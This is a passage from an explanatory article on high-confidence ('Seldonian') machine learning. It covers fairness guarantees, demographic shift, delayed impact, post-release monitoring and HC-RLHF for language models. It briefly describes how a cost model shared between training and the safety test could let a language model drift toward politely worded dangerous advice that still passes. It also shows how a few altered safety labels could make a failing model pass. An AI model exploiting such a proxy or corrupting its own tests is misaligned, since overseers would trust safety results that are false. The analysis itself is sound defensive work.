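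The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in the trials. Without the second simulated patient it sometimes failed, but in well under 5% of runs. It could return new settings after as little as a month of data, and always had by about 180 days.

The safety requirement caused little delay. The unconstrained algorithm needed about 75 days of data before it was safe in 95% of runs, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began returning new settings frequently with about the same amount of data. Until then, the patient kept the doctor's original ranges.

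Two hundred trials on one simulated adult produced no failures, which puts the failure rate for that patient below 1.5%. Thomas and colleagues give detailed results only for this patient, but they report that the approach also worked for all ten adults in the simulator. They do not propose using the algorithm on real patients as it stands, and their simple calculator ignored insulin still active from earlier injections.

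Collecting the data would also be harder in real life. The doctor's ranges deliberately included settings that often cause dangerously low blood sugar, and a real patient would have to use randomly chosen settings for weeks. The settings have to vary somewhat, because an algorithm can't learn how other settings would perform if the patient always uses the same ones.

### The price in accuracy and data

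How much accuracy a constraint costs depends on how strongly it conflicts with good predictions. In the job-applicant example, the groups' average résumé scores are 1 and −1, so a line with slope θ predicts averages that differ by 2θ, while the true averages differ by 2. Keeping the gap in errors to 0.1 therefore requires

2 − 2θ ≤ 0.1, or θ ≥ 0.95

The most accurate slope is 0.67. If aptitude within each group and the noise in the scores both have a variance of 1, changing the slope to 0.95 raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91, an increase of more than a third. More data can't reduce this increase, because the constraint itself causes it. In the student data, by contrast, a line could nearly close the gap with only slightly larger errors.

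A guaranteed bound requires more data. In the same example, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 30 times as many applicants as the one with Student's t. It never returned an unacceptable line, although δ allowed it to do so in 5% of runs, so it was far more cautious than the user had asked for.

In Hoag and colleagues' invented house-price example, the constraint required similar accuracy in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression violated this constraint every time. The toolkit began to return models at about 1,000 records, and its models never violated the constraint, but they were less accurate. The researchers chose this example to illustrate possible trade-offs, so the 1,000-record figure is not a guide for other projects.

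A hospital can estimate beforehand how well the procedure would work on its own data. The toolkit includes a library that trains models repeatedly on data sets of different sizes. It then plots their accuracy, how often the algorithm returned a model, and how often that model broke the constraint. The hospital could run this on its 8,000 candidate records to see how often to expect NSF, without using the safety data.

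### Fairness for tasks that nobody knows yet

Sometimes one organisation prepares the data and others build the classifiers. The hospital might convert each patient's record into a list of numbers, called a representation, and let other departments train classifiers on those numbers. The hospital can't run a safety test on those classifiers when it prepares the data, because they don't exist yet.

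Luo and colleagues therefore set a stronger requirement. No classifier that uses the representation, for any task, may have a gap in positive rates above ε. Their method limits mutual information, which measures how much information the representation contains about a person's group. If it contains very little, no classifier that uses it can have very different positive rates for the groups. The safety test puts an upper confidence bound on a quantity that is at least as large as the mutual information.

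The strict version was too cautious. On American income data, with a user-set tolerance of 20 percentage points and δ = 0.1, it limited mutual information to 0.0044. The algorithm returned a representation in every run and kept the measured gap near zero, but it removed so much information that models using the representation predicted income relatively poorly.

The researchers then loosened the limit to 0.32 for a tolerance of 8 points, more than 70 times the strict limit for the looser 20-point tolerance. The representations became about as useful as those from rival methods, and gaps above 8 points occurred in at most 10% of runs. But the researchers estimated the new limit rather than proving that it keeps every gap below 8 points, and they acknowledge that this version no longer carries the formal guarantee.

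Another trial used photographs of faces, from which later users might want to predict gender or age. The method was adjusted using only the gender labels, with the age labels kept hidden. The gap between ethnic groups stayed within the limit on both tasks in at least 90% of runs, which is encouraging for tasks the developer hasn't foreseen.

The trial was too small to confirm a 10% failure rate. It used 60 training sets per data set, but these came from ten resamples, each cut to six sizes, so there were only ten runs per size. Even ten independent runs without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 26%.

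*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* replaces mutual information with a direct search for the worst classifier. For two groups, the gap in positive rates equals

|Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S)

where Ŷ is a classifier's decision and S is the person's group, each coded as 0 or 1. The classifier with the largest gap is therefore the one whose decisions follow group membership most closely. Developers train a model, called an adversary, to guess people's groups from the representation, and then measure its gap on the safety data.

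This is not too conservative, as the earlier bound was, but the proof assumes the best possible adversary, and in practice developers can only train a good one. Suppose the limit is 8 points and the trained adversary finds a gap of 4, but a better one would have found 12. The representation could pass even though a later classifier might exceed the limit. Collecting more safety data would not help, because the problem is the adversary's failure to find the larger gap.

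The trials covered three real data sets with two or three tasks each. According to the paper, six competing methods either broke the limit in at least 10% of runs or produced less accurate predictions.

### A language model judged by another model

In June 2025, Chittepu and colleagues applied the procedure to language models, which developers often train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm.

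People also supply the data for the cost model, by marking which of two answers to a prompt is more harmful. The cost model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score C(x, y), trained to fit

Pr(y₁ is more harmful than y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(x, y₂) − C(x, y₁)))

The constraint then limits the average score of the language model's answers:

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ

Here τ is the highest average cost that the user accepts. Nobody has to define harm separately, because the cost model serves as the definition. This helps when a harm is hard to put into a formula, but it has some odd consequences.

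Because the constraint limits an average, many very safe answers can offset a terrible one. If 99 answers score −5 and one scores +100, the average is about −4, which meets a limit of zero. A limit on the share of answers that people consider harmful would be closer to what most users want.

The zero point of the scores is also arbitrary. The training formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its value, but a model that passed before might now fail. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. A developer who wants zero to separate harmless answers from harmful ones should have people label some answers and check the score at which the harmful ones begin.

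During training, HC-RLHF uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n_s

B is the number of answers in each training step, n_s is the number of safety prompts, and t is about 1.3 for δ = 0.1. With 128 answers per step and 4,000 safety prompts, K would be about 0.5. The safety test uses Student's t on the scores of answers to held-out prompts and adds a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so a model that satisfies the training constraint should pass comfortably.

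To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the method 30 times on the smallest of their three language models, with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1. None of the returned models broke the constraint on a large held-out data set. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5%, which only just supports the guaranteed limit of 10%. But they created the training sets by resampling the original collection, so anything unusual about it could have affected every run.

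Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the results would have been the same without it. The experiment suggests that pessimistic training works in this setting, but it can't show how well the test catches unsafe models. Researchers could measure this by deliberately training models slightly over the limit and counting how many pass.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, which has neither the pessimistic margin nor the final test. It used a model with 3 billion parameters, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 safety prompts. Lower values of τ are stricter:

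| Limit on average cost (τ) | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met | Met |
| −4 | Met | Met |
| −7 | Met | Met |
| −9 | Broken | Met |
| −12 | Broken | Met |

The difference appears only at the two strictest limits, where we would expect a safety margin to help. Each result comes from a single trial, which Chittepu and colleagues say is not enough to establish a failure rate.

More seriously, HC-RLHF uses the same cost model to score answers in training and in the safety test, even though the test prompts are new. In the hospital case, doctors' judgements about the patients held out for the safety test play no part in training the classifier. If the cost model gives low scores to dangerous advice that is politely worded, training may push the language model towards such advice, and the safety test will count it as harmless. Adding safety prompts would only increase the statistical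 confidence in this wrong result.

For part of their evaluation, the researchers used an outside judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to compare HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's answers to 100 new prompts. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4o mini rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the methods were equally good. It also rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful, 55 to 30, which is stronger evidence of a difference.

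These comparisons show which method did better, but not how often either one causes harm. To measure that, people would have to label a random sample of the final model's answers. Developers could then apply the exact binomial bound to the share that people judged harmful.

### Who ran the trials

Philip Thomas, the lead author of the 2019 paper, is an author of the toolkit paper, both papers on fair representations and the HC-RLHF paper. Hoag and colleagues note that members of the group have also built versions for populations that change after training and for long-term fairness. The method's designers therefore ran these trials themselves, and chose the data sets, the tolerances and the settings of the rival methods.

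This is normal for new methods, and the group has made its work easy to check. Thomas and colleagues published the data and code for their 2019 experiments, and the later papers link to their code. An outside team could rerun the student experiment with tighter tolerances, or give each rival method the same safety test.

The trials also leave out much of what would happen in a hospital. They used existing records, invented data, simulated patients and collections of prompts. In the student experiment, for example, the grades were already in the records, and each test sample came from the same pool as the training data. A hospital would have to obtain reliable labels itself, and its future patients may differ from its past ones. Thomas and colleagues call their applications a proof of principle and warn against using the resulting models as they are.

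## When people, data or use change after release

The framework's guarantee covers only the population the hospital drew its safety data from. If the hospital's patient population changes, a model that passed the test can break a limit even though the model is the same.

Take the sixth candidate, which referred 42% of group A and 38% of group B. Suppose 40% of group B's patients were 65 or older, and the model referred 62% of them and 22% of the younger ones. That gives the overall rate for group B:

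0.40 × 62% + 0.60 × 22% = 38%

A year later, a clinic for older people opens in the area where most of group B lives, and the share of older patients in group B falls to 20%. The model treats each patient exactly as before, but group B's referral rate is now:

0.20 × 62% + 0.80 × 22% = 30%

Group A is still at 42%, so the gap has grown from 4 points to 12 and exceeds the limit of 10. The model may be making no more mistakes than before. If older patients really are urgent more often, group B now has less need, and the hospital should reconsider the limit before blaming the model.

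A change in the size of the groups would not have this effect. If twice as many patients came from group B, with the same mix of ages, the referral rate in each group would stay the same, and so would the gap. But the miss limit applies to urgent patients from both groups together, so a change in group sizes can affect whether the model meets it. Suppose a model misses 1% of urgent patients in group A and 7% in group B. With equal numbers of urgent patients in each group, it misses 4% overall and meets the limit. If group B grows to three quarters of urgent patients, the model misses 5.5% overall and exceeds the limit.

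Demographic and income data for US states shifted enough between 2014 and 2018 that a classifier trained on the earlier data could have become less accurate and less fair. A classifier can also cause the data to change. Loan applicants may alter what they report once they know how a lender decides, and nurses may learn that entering "chest pain" gets a patient seen quickly.

### Testing for a change the hospital expects

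Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, describe Seldonian algorithms that allow for a change in the mix of people. They call these algorithms Shifty. Shifty adds three steps to the usual procedure:

1. The user picks an attribute whose proportions may change, such as age band, and states either the new proportions or a range for each one.
2. In the safety test, the algorithm gives each record a weight, so that the weighted sample has the new proportions.
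3. It computes the upper confidence bound from the weighted values. If the user gave ranges, it takes the highest bound for any mix within them.

The method needs no records from the new population, but it does assume that

Pr(X, Y, S | T = t) is the same before and after the change

where T is the attribute that shifts, X is the model's input, Y is the right answer and S is the group that the fairness definition protects. In words, the number of people in each category may change, but the people within a category must stay alike.

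The hospital has to choose T carefully. If T were age band alone, the method would require group B's share of each age band to stay the same, which it doesn't when the new clinic draws away only group B's older patients. Defining T as the combination of group and age band, with four categories, removes that requirement.

The weight for a category is its new share divided by its old share, with both shares calculated only from the records that the rate covers. In group B, each older patient gets a weight of 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 and each younger one 0.80/0.60 = 1.33. The safety data contain 248 referred older patients, who now count as 124, and 132 referred younger ones, who count as 176. The weighted total is 300 of 1,000, which is the 30% calculated above.

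The table applies this to the sixth candidate for several possible mixes, with δ = 0.05 and a normal approximation:

| Share of group B aged 65 or over | Referral rate in B | Gap (points) | Upper bound (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in the safety data | 38% | 4 | 7.6 | Pass |
| 35% | 36% | 6 | 9.5 | Pass |
| 30% | 34% | 8 | 11.5 | NSF |
| 20% | 30% | 12 | 15.5 | NSF |

If the hospital expects the share to stay between 35% and 50%, the worst case is 35% and the candidate passes. If the share might fall to 30%, the result is NSF. A wider range protects against more changes but makes it harder to get a model. With many categories there are too many mixes to list, so Giguere and colleagues use a numerical optimiser to search for the worst one. Their software also bounds each group's rate separately before combining them, which is stricter than the calculation in the table.

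Reweighting can make a test much less precise when a small category grows. Suppose 30 of the 600 urgent patients in the safety data spoke through an interpreter, and the hospital expects this share to rise from 5% to 20%. Each of the 30 then has a weight of 4, so one missed patient among them counts as four. By a common rule of thumb, the 600 weighted records give about as much precision as 407 unweighted ones. If the safety data contained no such patients, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

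### How well the method worked, and which changes it leaves out

The experiments in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* used American income data and the Brazilian student records. For the income data, the fairness definitions compared black and white people while the proportions of the two sexes changed. In one version, the researchers gave the algorithm the change in one sex's share of the population, from 32% to 15%. In the other, they gave it only a range for the new share, 16% to 66%, and judged each model on the worst mix in that range.

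The experiments used 25 trials for each amount of data, with δ = 0.05. Shifty's failure rate after the change was always below 5%. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the limits before the change but often broke them afterwards. Even 25 trials without a failure would only put the true rate below about 11%, so any one setting gives only weak evidence. The combined evidence is stronger because the result held for five definitions and both data sets.

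Shifty achieved some of this success by not returning a model. In the student experiments with strict limits, such as a 5-point tolerance for equal opportunity, it usually returned NSF. Every rival method returned unfair models more than 5% of the time in those experiments, so the limits were hard for every method to meet.

It is less clear how much accuracy Shifty loses. The researchers report that the loss is minor and that Shifty needs slightly more data than an ordinary Seldonian algorithm. But in his dissertation, *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, Giguere (2021) says of an earlier version that protecting against a changing mix of students lowered accuracy and required more data under the disparate impact definition.

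Two outside teams have rerun the work. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, used the original code and confirmed that the models stayed fair, but could not confirm that they lost no accuracy. The other team is Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*. The notes published with its code, *fact guarantee*, report no unfair models and a 3% loss of accuracy. The "¬Re" in the title normally marks a replication that failed in some respect, so this favourable summary may leave something out.

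Better training may reduce this drawback. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compared Shifty with a method that adjusts the training data before fitting a new model. That method was fairer at similar or higher accuracy, even though Shifty was given the exact test population. However, Shifty was not trained on the adjusted data. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) notes that Shifty's test works with any way of training the classifier, so a developer could combine it with the data adjustment.

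In all these experiments, the researchers changed only the proportions, so the method's assumption held exactly. Hospitals can't limit changes in this way. A new monitor might read every pulse slightly higher, or a new infection might cause serious illness in young adults who would once have had a mild fever. The mix of ages would stay the same, so the weights would all be 1 and the method would give the same answer as before. Giguere and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail if the shift is of a different kind or falls outside the stated range. Giguere also developed algorithms for more general changes, but these again reduce accuracy and need more data.

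### Decisions that are fair today and harmful later

A classifier can meet a fairness limit on the day it decides and still leave a group worse off. Suppose a bank approves loans for 50 of every 100 applicants in group A and 30 of every 100 in group B. To achieve demographic parity, it raises group B's approvals to 50. Of the first 30 borrowers, 24 repay and 6 default. The 20 extra loans go to riskier applicants, of whom 10 repay and 10 default. If repaying adds 40 points to a person's credit score and defaulting takes away 100, the average change across group B's 100 applicants is:

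- with 30 loans, (24 × 40 − 6 × 100) / 100 = +3.6 points
- with 50 loans, (34 × 40 − 16 × 100) / 100 = −2.4 points

The bank now treats the groups equally by its own definition, and group B's credit is getting worse.

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, put the later outcome into the constraint itself. Their algorithm, ELF, uses

g(θ) = τ − E[I under θ | group B]

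where I is a measure of how people fare later, such as their savings rate two years after the decision, with higher values being better. The threshold τ is the lowest average the user accepts. It could be the average under the present model, so that a new model must not leave the group worse off. A second constraint can protect group A in the same way.

The bank can't simply run a new model on old records, because the outcomes in those records followed from the old model's decisions. ELF therefore weights each outcome by

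(probability of that decision under the new model) / (probability under the old model)

If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 50% of the time and the new one would approve 80%, outcomes for these applicants get a weight of 1.6 after an approval and 0.4 after a refusal. The weighted average estimates what would have happened under the new model, and the safety test puts a confidence bound on that estimate.

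This requires unusual records, each containing the input, the group, the old decision, the probability with which the old model made it, and an outcome that may take years to appear. For each kind of person, the old model must also have sometimes made every decision the new model might make. A triage classifier with a fixed threshold always makes the same decision for the same input, so its records don't show what would have happened under the other decision. To find out, a hospital would have to randomly choose some of the patients its model marks urgent and make them wait. This might be acceptable for borderline cases but not for a suspected heart attack.

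Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care. The classifier predicted who would have a full-time job after leaving care, and the constraints required that neither Black nor white youths do worse than under the existing classifier, with δ = 0.1 for each group. In 500 trials for each amount of data, ELF never returned a model that broke either constraint. Fairlearn and other methods that enforce only present-day fairness always broke the constraint for Black youths, and often or always broke the one for white youths too.

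ELF returned no model when given fewer than 1,000 records, but it returned one 91% of the time when given 4,096. With 1,000 records, its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the other methods, and the difference shrank with more data.

The later outcomes were invented, however. For each person, the researchers computed

impact = α × prediction + (1 − α) × random noise

with α = 0.9 in the main experiment and the prediction coded as 0 or 1. The noise had a different average for each race, but no model could change it. The constraint therefore came down to asking that the new model give each race positive predictions about as often as the old one. The trial is good evidence that ELF's statistics work. It is weak evidence that anyone can measure and control the real effect of a prediction on a young person's life.

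ELF also relies more than most methods on the assumption that conditions stay the same. A bank may have to wait several years to learn how borrowers fared, and the economy may change in that time. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the assumption unreasonable.

### Corrupted records

The cases so far involve accurate records of a population that later changed. Records may also be wrong from the start because of a software fault, a careless entry or deliberate tampering.

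Errors in the candidate data do limited damage because, although they may produce a worse model, that model still has to pass a test on sound safety data. Errors in the safety data are more dangerous because a few can change the result. Suppose a model misses 30 of the 600 urgent patients, which is a clear failure. If somebody recorded 10 of those 30 as non-urgent, an error in 0.5% of the safety data, the model would appear to miss only 20 of 590 urgent patients and would pass.

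The hospital can defend itself by deciding beforehand how many corrupted records the test should withstand, and passing a model only if it would still pass after the worst possible changes to that many records. To withstand five hidden misses, it would accept at most 15 recorded misses instead of 20. With this stricter limit, a model with a true miss rate of 3% would pass the miss test only 28% of the time instead of 73%. Preventing errors is usually less burdensome. The hospital can keep a protected copy of the original records, limit who can edit them, and have independent doctors recheck a random sample of the labels.

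Weighted tests are easier to corrupt. If the bank's old model approved a kind of applicant only 1% of the time and the new one would approve them 80% of the time, one false record of a happy borrower counts as 80 records. A developer can limit this by capping the weights, for example at 10. When outcome scores can't be negative, a cap can only lower the estimated benefit, which makes the test more cautious but also makes NSF more likely for a new model that differs greatly from the old one.

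### Monitoring without constant false alarms

Since the hospital can't foresee every change, it has to keep measuring after release. It needs to log enough to recalculate both limits and find the cause of a problem:

| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including blanks, and the model's version and threshold | To reproduce a decision and notice changes in how nurses fill in the form |
| The patient's group and age band | To follow the referral gap and the mix within each group |
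| The model's decision and the nurse's final one | To see how often nurses overrule the model, and for whom |
| A later judgement of whether the patient was urgent | To measure the miss rate |

The hospital can calculate the referral gap the same day, but the miss rate takes longer and is easy to underestimate. If the model marks an urgent patient "not urgent", the patient may go home before seeing a doctor, and then nobody records the miss. The hospital should follow up a random sample of the patients marked "not urgent". The doctors who judge them shouldn't know what the model decided, or their labels may be biased towards its decisions.

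Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many candidates raises the chance of a wrong pass. If a model is exactly at its limit and is tested every month at the 5% significance level on independent samples, it has a 46% chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year. Staff who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real one.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) proposes a way to look at the results continuously, whereas earlier statistical tests of fairness mostly needed a fixed-size batch of records. In this method, a hypothetical sceptic bets throughout the audit that the system is unfair. The bets are designed to make money if she is right, so a large fortune is evidence of unfairness.

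The hospital could use this for its miss limit. The sceptic starts with a stake of 1. For every urgent patient, she multiplies her money by 2 if the model misses the patient and by 0.947 if it doesn't. When the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

so she gains nothing on average. With a lower miss rate she loses. A theorem known as Ville's inequality says that in a game like this, the chance that her money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check after every patient, sound the alarm at 20, and keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period.

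If the miss rate rises to 10%, the alarm sounds after roughly 145 urgent patients, or about two weeks in a department that sees 300 a month. If the rate rises to 8%, the alarm sounds after about 525 patients. At 6%, this sceptic loses money on average and may never raise the alarm, because her bets suit a rate near 10%. The hospital can split the stake among several sceptics who bet on different rates, and add up their money.

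A long period with few misses also delays detection. After 300 urgent patients with only 9 misses, the sceptic's money has shrunk below 0.0001. If the miss rate then jumped to 10%, she would need about 605 patients to reach the alarm level of 20. The hospital can start a new sceptic each month and raise the alarm level to 240, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm across a year's twelve sceptics at 5%. A new sceptic would then need about 265 patients to detect a miss rate of 10%.

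Similar tests can use the inputs instead of the misses, so they can raise an alarm before a doctor has judged the cases. *Conformal Policy Control* recommends one family, conformal martingales, for detecting a change in the cases a system receives. Such an alarm shows that the patients have changed, but not that the model has become unsafe.

### When to withdraw or retest the model

The hospital should write its rules for alarms before release, because afterwards people will be tempted to explain an alarm away. If the alarm on the miss limit goes off, the nurses should take triage back at once while the staff look for the cause. An alarm on the referral gap may have an innocent explanation, such as the new clinic, so the staff might first compare how many patients in each group were truly urgent.

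If only the mix of patients has changed, the hospital can recalculate the weighted bound from its old safety data without waiting for new labels. The model needs a new safety test with fresh data if anyone retrains it, moves its threshold, changes the form that nurses fill in or takes it to another hospital.

A new use can make the old test irrelevant even if the patients and the model stay the same. The staff accepted a 5% miss rate when "not urgent" meant a longer wait with nurses nearby. If the hospital later sends these patients home, a miss becomes far more dangerous, and the limit would be too loose even though the measured rate would still be within it. The HC-RLHF guarantee for language models also covers only prompts like those in its safety data, so a company that turns a homework helper into a medical adviser can't rely on it.

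A year without alarms does not justify keeping a model in use indefinitely, because monitoring may miss a bad model when there are few records. The hospital should therefore repeat the original safety test on a fresh random sample, perhaps once a year.

### Limiting how far a new policy departs from the old one

With the procedure described so far, the hospital either uses a new model or keeps its present practice. *Conformal Policy Control* describes a compromise between the two. It takes a policy already known to be safe enough, π₀, and a new one trained for better performance, π, and limits how much more often the new policy may choose any action:

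π_β(action) ∝ min( π(action), β × π₀(action) )

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose that, for one kind of patient, the present policy calls a doctor 60% of the time, asks for a nurse's review 30% of the time and lets the patient wait 10% of the time. The new policy would do these things 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. With β = 2, waiting is capped at 20%, twice its present share, and rescaling gives shares of 17%, 50% and 33%. A very small β gives back the present policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

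The method chooses β using records collected under the current policy. Starting with the smallest value, it reweights these records to estimate the average harm under the combined policy and adds a margin for the next, unseen case. It then raises β, stopping before the estimate exceeds the user's limit. This works even for a policy that somebody else trained, as long as the method can compute how likely each policy is to choose each action.

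The guarantee also differs from a Seldonian one. It concerns expected loss, the average harm over all the ways that the records and future cases might turn out:

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here α is the user's limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen β could change if one record were swapped for another. When ε is small, the average harm is at most slightly above α.

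Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the limit is 5% of urgent patients missed. If nine runs in ten produce a policy that misses 2% of them and the tenth produces one that misses 32%, the average is exactly 5%, which satisfies a limit on expected loss. But this violates a Seldonian guarantee with δ = 0.05, which allows at most 5 runs in 100 to exceed the limit. Conversely, if 95 runs in 100 produce a model that misses 5% of urgent patients and the other 5 produce one that misses all of them, the Seldonian guarantee holds, although the average is almost 10%.

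A hospital that releases a single model has good reason to prefer the Seldonian guarantee, because it will never see the other runs in the average. An average better suits a company that recalibrates hundreds of systems and cares about total harm.

Limits on averages also tend to be less cautious. In one experiment, *Conformal Policy Control* used a related method, which limits expected loss, to filter false claims out of a language model's medical answers. The method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, and often many more, because Learn then Test has to meet its limit with high probability.

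The policy method itself was tested on a simulated task of designing biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of the sequences the system proposed were soon unusable. Limiting this share gave better final designs in some settings, because the system wasted fewer attempts.

The combined policy chooses at random, so for triage it has the same drawback as a randomized classifier. It also needs a current policy whose average harm is already within the limit. The proof requires exact weights, but the software only approximates them. The guarantee also assumes that the patient population doesn't change. If it does, the hospital has to calibrate β again on new records or accept that the average harm may exceed its limit.
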